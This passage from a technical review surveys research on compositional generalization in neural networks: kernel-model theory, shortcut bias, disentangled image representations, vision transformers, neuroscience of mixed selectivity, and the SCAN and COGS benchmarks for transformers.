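If the training set contains only the pairs that include a 0, and $s$ is 0.5, the model shrinks every new sum by a third, so it answers 4 for 4 + 2. More training data reduces the shrinkage, but slowly. With $s = 1$, the model shrinks new sums by half when $p$ is 1 and still by a fifth when $p$ is 4. The shrinkage is the same whether the held-out numbers lie inside or outside the range of the chosen ones.

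The network's design affects $s$. In random ReLU networks, whose neurons turn negative sums into zero, the full conjunction becomes more prominent with depth. Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that in the limit of infinite depth, only the full conjunction remains and the model becomes a lookup table.

### Rules that the model can and cannot extend

Some tasks need conjunction features. In a task that Lippl and Stachenfeld call context dependence, a cue tells the network whether to judge an object by its colour or by its shape. Adding up separate values for cue, colour and shape doesn't work, because each colour would have the same value whatever the cue. A conjunction-wise sum solves the task by using a term for cue and colour that gives the answer when the cue is "colour", and a term for cue and shape that gives it when the cue is "shape". Each term is zero otherwise. The model can then handle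 a new pairing of colour and shape, provided each colour and each shape has already appeared with each cue.

The proviso matters if, for example, a second cue also means "judge by colour" but the training set never pairs it with red. Someone who realized that the two cues were synonyms would know what to do. The kernel model has no term for the second cue with red, and it can't use the term it learned for the first cue with red.

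The model cannot generalize on transitive equivalence. In this task, items A, B and C belong to one class and D, E and F to another, and the model must say whether two items belong to the same class. From A = B and B = C, a reasoner can infer A = C. Suppose the held-out pairs include A–C and D–F, which match, and A–F and D–C, which don't. A model that adds one value per item gives the two matching pairs the same combined total as the other two, so it cannot score both matching pairs above both non-matching ones. Separate colour and shape neurons failed on black circles and white triangles for the same reason. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that the task has the same structure as exclusive-or, which the model cannot handle, whereas it can handle AND and OR.

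The model can solve ordering, which looks like a very similar task. If A > B and B > C, it can give each item a rank and compare two items by subtracting one rank from the other. The difference is a sum of one term per item.

Cheng and Lippl studied what happens when an ordering has an exception. In one of their examples, A > B > C and E > F > G are ordinary transitive orderings, but C, D and E form a loop like rock, paper and scissors. For a new pair, the model's output is only the difference between the two items' ranks. For a training pair, the output also includes a conjunction term, which the model can use to memorize the exception. With no conjunction features, the model ranks C, D and E equally and can't learn the loop, though it still infers that B > F. If it has only conjunction features, it learns the loop but can't infer anything about new pairs. With a mix of features it can do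 both, but the exception also distorts the ranks, so in some settings the model memorizes the loop and gets new comparisons wrong. When Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned pretrained language models on such orderings, the models generally followed the transitive rule and made the kinds of systematic mistakes that the theory predicts.

### Shortcut bias

Even when the right solution is within reach, training may settle on a different one. Suppose red means "yes" and green means "no", whatever the shape. We code these answers as +1 and −1, set $s = 1$ and ask about a green triangle:

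- After training on a red square and a green square, the model's answer is −1/2. The sign is right, and the memorization leak has halved the size.
- After training on a red triangle as well, the answer weakens to −2/7.

The extra example makes the answer worse, even though it is correct and introduces triangles for the first time. The only triangle in training was labeled "yes", so the model gives triangles a small positive value. Answering by shape alone would get two of the three training examples right, and the model could memorize the third. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this partial reliance on a misleading correlation a shortcut bias.

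In the context dependence task, the bias can reverse the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld used two cues, each of which makes one of two features relevant. Three values of each feature indicate category 1 and three indicate category 2. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Two-thirds of the remaining cases belong to category 1 when the first feature is relevant, and two-thirds belong to category 2 when the second is. Predicting the category from the cue alone therefore gives the right answer in two-thirds of the training cases and the wrong answer in every held-out case.

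The kernel models answered either all the held-out cases correctly or none of them. In the hardest version, they succeeded only if conjunctions of two parts were prominent compared with single parts. Models in which single parts and the full three-way conjunction were prominent used the cue and memorized the exceptions. Many more models succeeded in an easier version, which leaves out only 4 of the 36 feature combinations, so the cue predicts 9/16 of the training answers. Two networks with equally well separated features can give opposite answers because they differ in depth or type of neuron. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity may explain why studies disagree about whether disentangled representations help.

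### Tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the predictions on three kinds of image network with all layers trained. They gave convolutional networks pairs of handwritten digits, and gave residual networks and vision transformers pairs of small photographs from ten categories. Each category stood for a part, and they reassigned categories to parts at random for each of ten runs.

A conjunction-wise sum described the networks' answers to held-out combinations very well. For the convolutional networks on context dependence, it generally accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation. That is weaker support than it sounds, because the correct answers to both tasks are themselves sums of this kind, and any network that solved them would fit. The networks' mistakes are better evidence:

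| Prediction | Convolutional networks | Residual networks and vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| New sums shrink in proportion | Yes | Yes, with more noise |
| Less shrinkage when the two images are further apart | Yes | Yes, but barely for vision transformers |
| Worse than chance on the hardest version of context dependence | Yes | Yes |
| Better than chance on the easier versions | Yes | Yes |

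Each unit in the early layers of a convolutional network responds to a small patch of the image, so digits that are close together produce more conjunction features. The second prediction depends on this effect, which Lippl and Stachenfeld confirmed by measuring similarities in an intermediate layer. Few other researchers have used a measurement of internal structure to predict errors on held-out combinations. Larger training sets also reduced the shrinkage, as predicted, and extra fully connected layers made generalization worse.

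The theory predicted exact amounts less accurately. Convolutional networks in which single parts were more prominent before training tended to shrink new sums less, but the shrinkage did not follow the formula. The residual networks and vision transformers did not fit their training sets perfectly, which may have affected their results.

Representations learned from images can violate the assumption about similarity. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained readouts on the features of 1,800 existing models designed to separate factors such as shape and position. On average across many tasks, the readouts were still roughly additive and failed on transitive equivalence. But the prominence of single parts no longer predicted the error on addition, probably because neighbouring positions had similar representations.

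### When training changes the features

The theorem's main limitation is that it assumes fixed features, whereas deep networks learn theirs. In lazy learning, which occurs when a network is very wide or starts with large weights, the features change little during training and the network behaves much like a kernel model. In rich learning, which occurs when the initial weights are small, the features change considerably. The convolutional networks in the addition experiments had changed substantially by the end of training, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them even where its predictions held.

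Rich learning can overcome the limit on transitive equivalence. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained the same type of ReLU network with and without rich learning, and only the rich networks generalized to new pairs. Inside them, each unit had identical weights for equivalent items. Training had favoured a small number of distinct features, so a unit that responded to A with B also responded to B with C, and therefore to A with C. This is still a conjunction unit, but it joins classes instead of individual items, so it contributes to pairs that were absent from training. A researcher who found a unit for "A and B" would need to check whether it also responds to A with C before predicting anything from it. Convolutional networks trained on digit pairs also generalized to new pairs when the digits were far enough apart, but not at all when they overlapped completely.

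Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, found a similar contrast in a harder test, judging whether two symbols are the same when neither symbol appeared in training. Each symbol is a random vector, $z$. They first built a solution by hand from four units. Two units add the two symbols' entries together and count towards "same", while the other two subtract one symbol's entries from the other's and count towards "different". If the symbols are identical, the subtraction gives exactly zero and the network answers "same". If they differ, the "different" units usually win, provided their readout weight is large enough. With a weight $\rho$ times that of the "same" units, the probability of a correct answer is

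$$\frac{2}{\pi}\tan^{-1}(\rho),$$

or about 94 per cent for $\rho = 10$. Rich networks arrived at weights with this structure after seeing few symbols. Lazy networks could also learn the task, but the number of training symbols they needed grew with the length of the vectors, at worst as its square. That lazy networks could succeed at all doesn't contradict the theorem, since random vectors overlap to varying degrees and new symbols partly resemble old ones.

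Rich learning doesn't remove every failure. Rich ReLU networks still used the cue as a shortcut in the hardest version of context dependence. On addition, rich networks shrank their predictions for new sums after training on pairs containing 0, but generalized perfectly after training on pairs containing −4 or 4. The kernel formula predicts shrinkage in both cases, and it predicts no advantage for numbers inside the training range.

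Learned features also cannot supply information that the training set lacks. Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studied networks that learn a position for each item and a displacement for each relation. If relation $x$ leads from $a$ to $b$, and $y$ leads from $b$ to $c$, then $z$ should lead from $a$ to $c$, so the displacement for $z$ should be the sum of the other two. But if every training example of $z$ involves items that appear nowhere else, the network can fit all its data with almost any displacement for $z$, and further training on the same facts won't determine the right one. Adding one fact, that $z$ leads from some $a$ to its $c$, does determine it. With this fact, Rydel's networks with two or three layers of weights answered all the held-out questions correctly, while copies trained without it answered about 3 per cent correctly.

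### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar debate about conjunctions. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category in the human brain* explains that a neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to a combination of features differs from the sum of its responses to each feature. The red-square neuron is an extreme case. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) drew attention to such mixtures in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and flexible behaviour. A simple readout can learn almost any rule from a population of neurons with varied mixtures, just as it can from conjunction features in a kernel model. It is less clear how common these neurons are. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal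 Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in two areas where one might expect it.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, asked whether a brain can have this flexibility and still generalize. Monkeys learned to respond to four images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. The researchers trained a linear decoder to read which rules were in force from neural activity on some types of trial, then tested it on the others, much like testing a "red" probe on a new shape. Such decoders generalize perfectly if four conditions form a square in the space of neural activity, but they can't read exclusive-or, whereas randomly scattered conditions let a decoder read every grouping but not generalize. A moderately distorted square allows both generalization and the reading of every grouping, and recordings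 from all three brain areas they studied showed both properties. In the worked example, a small $s$ also distorts the square moderately. A decoder that relies on the distortion will have some memorization leak, but it can still give the right yes-or-no answer.

Neural codes also change with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from 376 prefrontal neurons as two macaques learned that the exclusive-or of a colour and a shape predicted a reward. At first the neurons had randomly mixed selectivity, much like random kernel features, and colour, shape and their exclusive-or could all be read from their activity. With training, colour and shape became harder to read, but the exclusive-or did not. When the researchers introduced new stimuli, the activity these evoked came to line up with the existing exclusive-or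 direction, so the same readout could work for both the old and new stimuli. A kernel model with fixed features resembles the early stage of learning but does not model the later ones.

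## Image models with separated factors

A representation is disentangled if it encodes each factor of the input, such as colour or position, separately. Several studies of image models found little or no link between disentanglement and performance on held-out combinations of factors, while others found a clear one. Researchers had long hoped for such a link, since a network with separate codes for "red" and "triangle" seems able to handle a red triangle. The conflicting studies differ in where in the network the factors were separate and in which combinations the researchers held out, and both differences affect the results.

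### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress an image into a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstruct it. In the β-VAE, a popular version, the bottleneck might hold ten numbers, and a setting called β controls how heavily training penalizes the information they carry. Researchers raised β hoping the network would use a different number for each factor.

In 2021 and 2022, Milton Montero and colleagues tested whether autoencoders of this kind could reconstruct pictures of held-out combinations. They chose the combinations by hand to make some tests harder than others, and found that success had little to do with how well a model separated the factors. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) summarizes the later study as showing that a model could be highly disentangled and still fail when factors interact. Colour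 and shape don't interact in this sense, because changing an object's colour doesn't change its shape.

In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) tested how easily a simple readout could use a network's representation. One of their datasets, dSprites, contains every combination of three shapes, six sizes, ten rotations and 32 × 32 positions, or about 184,000 pictures. They trained autoencoders without labels on a random tenth of the pictures, froze the networks, and used 500 labelled pictures from the same tenth to train linear readouts for shape, size and the other factors. They then tested the readouts on the remaining nine-tenths, which were all new combinations.

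Raising β tended to improve the autoencoders' scores on standard measures of disentanglement but made the readouts worse. In most cases the best value of β was zero, which removes the pressure. Readouts also did better on the layers just before or after the bottleneck than on the bottleneck itself, where the factors were supposed to be separate. Another kind of network, which had to describe each picture in a short sequence of invented symbols, generalized better than the β-VAEs. But a standard score for how compositional its messages were did not predict how well it generalized either.

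A high β also restricts how much information gets through the bottleneck, so these results don't show that separation is harmful. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared networks that encode each factor as a single number with versions that use a vector of several numbers. In all four designs tested, the vector version did better on new combinations. For one relative of the β-VAE, tested on pictures of a coloured object in a room, accuracy rose from 47 to 98 per cent even though a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.65 to 0.31. The bottleneck's capacity seems to have mattered more than separation. Among the vector versions, the better-separated networks did better at classifying factors but not at estimating their numerical values.

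Test scores also depend on which combinations are held out. Each dSprites picture has 78 others that differ from it in only one factor, and a random tenth of the dataset will contain about eight of them. A readout can therefore do well on a random split without separating every factor from every other. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 5,000 image models while controlling how closely test objects could resemble training objects. On dSprites and the room pictures, most models were almost perfect when every test object shared at least two relevant factors with some training object. Their accuracy fell when some test objects shared only one, although the amount and variety of training data were the same.

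### Drawing a bump in the hole

A β-VAE can fail because it never separated the factors properly. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, ruled this out by giving a network factors that were already separate. Their network is a decoder, the half of an autoencoder that draws the picture. It receives two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, through separate input neurons and must draw a blurred spot, or bump, at that position in a 28×28-pixel picture. The training positions formed a square ring around a hole. Every value of $x$ and every value of $y$ occurred in training, but no pair inside the hole did.

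When Liang and colleagues asked for a bump inside the hole, the decoder drew several bumps. These lined up with the requested point, some with the right $x$ and others with the right $y$. Suppose the request is for the exact centre. In training, the central $x$ occurred only with a $y$ near the top or bottom, and the central $y$ only with an $x$ near the left or right. The decoder superimposed pictures of this familiar kind. Its output $D$ was roughly

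$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar{y}) + D(\bar{x}, y),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the average input codes over the training set. The resemblances between its pictures also fitted a simple rule, on which two positions count as alike if they share $x$ or $y$. The task calls for "$x$ and $y$", but the decoder had learned something closer to "$x$ or $y$".

The decoder can't keep the coordinates apart all the way to the output, because a bump is itself a conjunction. The pixel in column $i$ and row $j$ should be bright only if $i$ is near $x$ and $j$ is near $y$. For a bump of width $\sigma$, its brightness is

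$$e^{-(i-x)^2/2\sigma^2} \times e^{-(j-y)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The network has to multiply a column term by a row term, or do something equivalent. Training rewards correct products around the ring, which the network can produce without learning a multiplication that also works in the hole.

To follow the coordinates through the layers, Liang and colleagues worked out how a layer's activations change when $x$ increases slightly, and likewise for $y$. Each change is a vector. Writing $g_{xx}$ and $g_{yy}$ for the squared lengths of the two vectors and $g_{xy}$ for their dot product, they defined a score,

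$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{g_{xx} + g_{yy}},$$

which is 1 if the vectors are at right angles and ½ if they are identical. The score fell from layer to layer, as did the accuracy of linear probes for the coordinates, and the representation became especially distorted around the hole. Liang and colleagues explain that the input coordinates form a complete square while the training pictures form a square with a hole, so the layers have to warp one into the other and mix $x$ with $y$ as they do so. The decline was fairly gradual, however, and by itself it doesn't establish that the mixing caused the failure.

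Networks can superimpose familiar pictures even when only one factor varies. Liang and colleagues also trained a network to draw one handwritten 4 at every angle except those between 160 and 200 degrees. For the missing angles, it drew a blend of the pictures at the two edges of the gap.

### Two repairs

Changing the training data can repair the decoder. Liang and colleagues added pictures of a vertical stripe at each value of $x$ and a horizontal stripe at each value of $y$. For these experiments they held out a corner of the picture, which is harder than a hole in the middle because the training positions no longer surround it. A decoder trained only on stripes drew two crossing stripes when given a new pair of coordinates. Adding a few bumps from outside the corner to the training data taught it to keep only the point where the stripes cross. Its early layers contained stripes, which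 its later layers turned into bumps.

Stripes also reduced the data the decoder needed. The number of training pictures required for 90 per cent accuracy grew as the cube of the picture's width with bumps alone, but only in proportion to the width with stripes and bumps together.

Part of this gain may have a simpler explanation, which is that the decoder needed some examples in which pixels deep inside the held-out region light up. Those pixels were dark in every picture in the original training set, whereas the stripes run through the region.

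The other repair leaves the data unchanged. Liang and colleagues built a decoder that first converts each value of $x$ and each value of $y$ into a pattern the size of the whole picture. They added two training penalties that together encourage stripes. One favours patterns made from a few products of a row and a column, and the other favours rows and columns that vary little. Without the penalties, this decoder had the lowest error on familiar positions but the highest on new ones. With both, it had the lowest error on new positions. The inputs, data and architecture were the same, so the change in the patterns' structure must have made the difference. But the researchers knew in advance that stripes were the right parts for this task, and they would rarely know the right parts for photographs.

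Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz also built the method of combination into a network. Their attention layer binds fillers to roles by tensor products, as Smolensky proposed. The task was to replace one factor of an object, such as its shape, and keep the rest. The layer made smaller errors than ordinary attention on held-out objects such as red squares, even when the objects' encoding included a component that mixed shape with colour. The test used only one layer and hand-encoded factors, so it does not show whether a network could learn such encodings from pictures.

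### Shape and colour in vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained several of these models to detect whether two objects matched in both colour and shape, using sixteen colours and sixteen shapes. The models included CLIP, pretrained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, pretrained on unlabelled images.

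Lepori and colleagues measured separation with a causal intervention. They searched for a part of the activations that carried an object's colour, replaced it with the corresponding part from another image, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. For example, if two squares differ only in colour, giving one the other's colour should change the answer from "different" to "same". In CLIP and DINOv2, these edits worked for colour and shape separately in the early layers, where attention mostly stays within each object. Later layers compare the objects, and from the fifth layer on the edits did no better than chance.

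The model hadn't simply memorized a list of colours, but it couldn't compare arbitrary vectors. Lepori and colleagues replaced the colours of both objects with vectors that matched no real colour. The comparison worked well when they made the new vector by adding two familiar ones, less well when they averaged them, and not at all when they used random vectors.

To test generalization, they trained six kinds of vision transformer on images in which each shape came in only two colours. Models in which edits to shape and colour worked better were also more accurate on unseen pairings. The autoencoder studies failed to find this positive link. The measure also has the advantage of testing whether the model uses the separated factors.

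An edit counts as a success only if the model then gives the right answer, so a model that is bad at comparing objects will get a low score however well it separates colour from shape. Accuracy on familiar pairings also rose with the score, as one would expect if the score partly reflects general competence. Lepori and colleagues also used some images of unseen pairings to find the edits. The models did not train on these images, but someone without them could not have calculated the same score in advance.

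Lepori and colleagues also tried to cause separation directly. They trained vision transformers from scratch, rewarding some for storing shape and colour in different parts of the activations and others for attending first within each object and then between the two objects.

| Extra reward in training | Accuracy on familiar pairings | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% |
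| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% |
| Attention within objects, then between them | 93.9% | 92.3% |

Rewarding the model for separating shape and colour improved accuracy on unseen pairings by 10 points, but it improved accuracy on familiar ones by 18. It mainly helped the model learn the task, and a gap between familiar and unseen pairings appeared where there had been almost none. The reward for attention isn't defined in terms of shape or colour, but it improved accuracy on unseen pairings more than the separation reward did. On a harder task, which required comparing two pairs of objects, the models needed both rewards to get far above chance.

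### Variety and quantity of training data

CLIP and DINOv2 had seen far more images than a network trained from scratch, and Lepori and colleagues suggest that this may explain their better performance. Uselis and colleagues tried to find out which property of the data matters. They trained a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, on grids of two factors, varying the number of values per factor and the number of pairings in which each value appears.

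With three values per factor and two training pairings for each value, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar pairings. Their accuracy fell by between 27 and 95 per cent on unseen pairings, although in every dataset accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3 to 17 per cent. Uselis and colleagues used the unseen pairings to choose the best checkpoint from training, which favoured the networks.

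For coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 per cent, to below the 33 per cent expected from guessing. The design of the grid probably explains this. If red 3s are the only red digits missing from training, every red digit the network has seen is evidence that red digits are not 3s. A network that uses colour as a clue to the digit will do well in training but worse than chance on red 3s. Lippl and Stachenfeld found networks using a cue as a shortcut in a similar way.

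Four times as many training pictures barely helped, and accuracy on unseen pairings still fell by 60 to 80 per cent. This was almost inevitable in that test, because each colour appeared with only one shape, so more pictures of the same pairings couldn't teach a network to tell colour from shape. But more pictures also failed to help with photographs of objects held by a robot arm, where each value appeared in two pairings. Training on more of the pairings did help. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 pictures, accuracy on unseen pairings was 66 per cent when training covered 40 per cent of the pairings and 95 per cent when it covered 80 per cent.

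The internal code also changed as the variety of pairings increased. Uselis and colleagues measured additivity as the fraction of variation in the activations that they could explain by adding one vector per value.

| Share of pairings in training | Linear probe trained on all pairings | Internal code | Accuracy on unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Below 80% | Factors mixed together | About chance |
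| 25–75% | About 100% | Additive structure begins to appear | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Additivity above 0.8, with the two factors nearly at right angles | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, a probe trained on every pairing identified both factors perfectly, while the network's own readout, trained on only some of them, made many mistakes. Additivity tracked the network's success more closely than the probe's accuracy did, but Uselis and colleagues calculated it from all the pairings, including those absent from training. A network that represents an unseen red triangle as the sum of its "red" and "triangle" vectors has already done much of what the test requires, so additivity measured this way can't serve as a forecast.

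### Why two pairings per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues also proved that if a network has an additive code, a linear readout can learn to handle every pairing from two training pairings per value. The table shows one neuron in such a network, with question marks for the held-out pairings.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Green | ? | 7 | 9 |
| Blue | 2 | ? | 7 |

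The neuron's activation is 3 higher for a green circle than for a red one. Under additivity, the difference is the same for triangles, so the activation for a red triangle must be 9 − 3 = 6. Similar steps give 4 for a green square and 5 for a blue circle. Doing this for every neuron gives the full vector of each held-out object. A larger grid takes more steps, but every cell can still be calculated as long as each training pairing shares a value with the next. With only one pairing per value, no two pairings share a value, so the held-out cells can't be calculated this way.

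Two pairings per value are enough only if chains of pairings connect all the values. Suppose training combines red and green only with squares and circles, and black and white only with triangles and stars. Every value occurs in two pairings, but no chain connects red to triangles. In the proof, the training pairings form a single loop, as in the table, which avoids this problem.

The last step is to build a readout for colour that ignores shape. One neuron can't do this, since the neuron in the table has an activation of 4 for both a red circle and a green square. The theorem therefore assumes that the network has enough dimensions for colour differences to point in different directions from shape differences. Uselis and colleagues note that this becomes impossible if there are too many values.

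The theorem also assumes that the additive code extends to the held-out pairings. We can't confirm this from the six known numbers, which allow only one check of whether the code is additive. If it is, the numbers for the red square, green circle and blue triangle must have the same total as those for the red circle, green triangle and blue square, and both totals are 15. When each value appears in two training pairings and the pairings form a single loop, there is only one such check per neuron, however large the grid, so the training pairings alone give very little evidence of whether the code is additive.

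The proof shows how little data a readout needs once the rest of the network has an additive code, but not that training on so few pairings will produce such a code. The ResNets that failed badly on unseen pairings had trained on a three-by-three grid with two pairings per value, the same arrangement as in the table.

### DINO and CLIP

Pretrained models might already have the kind of representation that the theorem requires. Uselis and colleagues froze several of these models, estimated a vector for each factor value from two pairings, as in the proof, and used the vectors to classify the remaining pairings. On every dataset, the best model exceeded 90 per cent accuracy for at least one factor. CLIP was best at colour and DINOv2 did better on shape, size and orientation, but no model was close to perfect on every factor.

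Uselis and colleagues then trained probes on abstract shapes with fourteen values per factor. If a model's representation were perfectly additive, a linear readout could in principle get every pairing right after training on two pairings per value, or 14 per cent of all pairings.

| Model | Linear probe, 25% of pairings | Linear probe, 93% | Nonlinear probe, 25% | Nonlinear probe, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
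| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 59% | 79% | 55% | 82% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 60% | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| DINOv2 | 68% | 86% | 70% | 95% |
| CLIP | 61% | 76% | 64% | 84% |

All four models fall well short of the theorem's ideal. Some of the shortfall may be a memorization leak, where the probe puts weight on features of particular pairings. But nonlinear probes do better, which suggests that the models also encode some of the information non-additively. Gaps in their training data may be one reason. Uselis and colleagues checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, and found that most pairs never do. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple" are among the pairs that rarely or never appear.

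The pairings in these tests, such as red triangles, were new to the probes but may well have appeared in CLIP's training data. The results are therefore much weaker evidence about how CLIP would respond to a combination missing from that data.

### Does the structure itself matter?

In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, additivity and accuracy both increased with the variety of training pairings, so the two would be correlated even if additivity had no effect on accuracy. Testing whether structure itself matters requires changing it while keeping the data the same. Liang and colleagues did this for images of bumps with their penalties, and Camposampiero and colleagues did it for a wider range of images by changing the architecture.

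One design gives each factor its own complete network, so nothing the shape network learns depends on colour labels. Another uses less compute by separating only the first layer and passing the results for each factor through one shared network. The table compares both designs with an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on the same pictures. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out objects for which a model gets every factor right.

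| Dataset | Ordinary network | Separate first layer | Completely separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes from visual puzzles (I-RAVEN) | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Objects held by a robot arm (MPI3D) | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| Cars (Cars3D) | 34% | 44% | 47% |
| Scenes with simple solids (CLEVR) | 25% | 54% | 54% |

Size doesn't explain the improvement, because the smaller design has only 6 to 16 per cent more parameters than the ordinary network. Architecture can therefore make a large difference on the same data. Camposampiero and colleagues caution that neither design guarantees fully separate factors, since a shape network can still use colour if colour helps to predict shape in the training set. Even the most accurate models in the table make many errors.

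In the bump experiment, an ordinary decoder given the same separated inputs failed when it trained only on bumps and succeeded when it also trained on stripes. The outcome depended on whether the later layers combined the coordinates in a way that still worked in the held-out region. Separation at one layer neither guaranteed success nor caused failure. This helps reconcile the negative autoencoder results with the positive ones. Montero and colleagues tested whether a decoder could draw new combinations, which depends on every layer after the bottleneck, whereas Uselis and colleagues measured additivity in the features that feed directly into a linear readout.

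None of these studies makes the comparison that would best show whether structure predicts generalization. Researchers would need to train many networks on the same pairings, measure each network's additivity from those pairings alone, and test whether the more additive networks do better on the remaining pairings. The additivity measurement would also have to improve on what they could predict from the training data alone. For the coloured digits, anyone could have guessed without looking inside either network that one trained on 80 per cent of the pairings would generalize better than one trained on 40 per cent.

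## Transformers trained on artificial commands

Artificial languages suit this kind of comparison because the researcher writes the grammar and knows exactly which commands a network was trained on. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, by An and Du, uses a simplified version of SCAN to test whether a measurement taken inside small transformers predicts their accuracy on harder commands. SCAN and COGS have shaped much of the research on systematic generalization in language.

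### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether networks could follow commands. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" should produce LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write out the actions. The table gives the accuracy of the best design on each test.

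| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands needing 24 to 48 actions, after training on at most 22 | 20.8% |
| New uses of "turn left", after training on it only by itself | 90.3% |
| New uses of "jump", after training on it only by itself | 1.2% |

"Turn left" was easier than "jump" because its action, LTURN, also appeared in the outputs for commands like "walk left", so the networks had more practice producing it. In training, JUMP appeared only as the response to the single word "jump".

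Lake and Baroni also looked inside a network that failed on "jump". Its state after reading "run" was close to its state after "look" (a cosine similarity of 0.73), but the closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. In a network trained on "jump" in many combinations, the state after "jump" was close to the states after the other verbs. These similarities matched the networks' behaviour, but anyone who knew how the two training sets differed could have guessed both. "Turn left" would have been a better test case because it also appeared only by itself in training, yet the networks mostly used it correctly.

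Even that success had gaps. One network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". Fodor and Pylyshyn had warned that networks could have arbitrary gaps of this kind.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, which a network must translate into logical formulas. Of its 21 kinds of generalization, 18 put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it did not appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training and as an object in the test, sometimes inside an embedded clause, as Hadley's strong systematicity requires. The other three kinds involve new structures. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training but subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than any training sentence does.

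Transformers and recurrent networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences but averaged only 16 to 35 per cent on the generalization set, and almost zero on new structures. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Accuracy also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. The content of the training set can't explain that variation, so it is worth testing whether measurements of internal structure predict it.

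### Scores since then

Specialized systems have since solved SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes MIRAGE, which was trained on randomly generated grammars and then scored 99.6 per cent on SCAN. Its results were nearly perfect on every version, including the one with longer sequences. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) objects that many near-perfect results depend on extra training data or on drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work beyond these tests.

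Large language models can also follow most SCAN commands without specialized training. In *The Curse of CoT* (2025), Gemini-1.5-pro scored 93 per cent and DeepSeek-V3 92 per cent when they answered directly. Newer models probably do better. But SCAN has been public since 2017 and may well have been in these models' training data, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models handle new combinations.

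Language models trained on SCAN's own examples still do poorly on some versions of it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on longer sequences was 12 to 23 per cent, about the same as for the best small recurrent networks in 2017. On "turn left" it was 69 to 79 per cent, which is worse than those networks. On COGS the models reached 81 to 84 per cent. Rewarding correct final answers, instead of training the models to imitate the answers word by word, raised these scores by up to 12 points.

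New structures remain harder than new words. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) reports a grammar-based parser that scored 100% on all 18 word tests in COGS and zero on sentences like "The cake on the table burned". The difficulty seems to lie in learning. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) writes the solution as a program of transformer-like operations and argues from this that a transformer could in principle interpret these sentences. The usual test of new structures is now SLOG, which adds 17 kinds to the three in COGS, according to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026).

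Even a perfect score on SCAN would not show that a model can work out which actions to take, because the commands spell them out. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained transformers to find a series of moves that turns one grid of digits into another. The largest model solved 79.6 per cent of ordinary held-out puzzles, but only 55.3 per cent of a set that included many puzzles in which the moves partly cancel one another. When Qi and colleagues supplied all the moves except the last, accuracy on that set rose to roughly the same level as on the ordinary puzzles.

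### Homomorphism error

A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves a way of combining things, so that combining two items and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping each item and then combining. An and Du measure how far a network departs from this. If $\Phi(e)$ is the network's state for an expression $e$ at some layer, the homomorphism error is

$$\mathrm{HE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\ \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\big],$$

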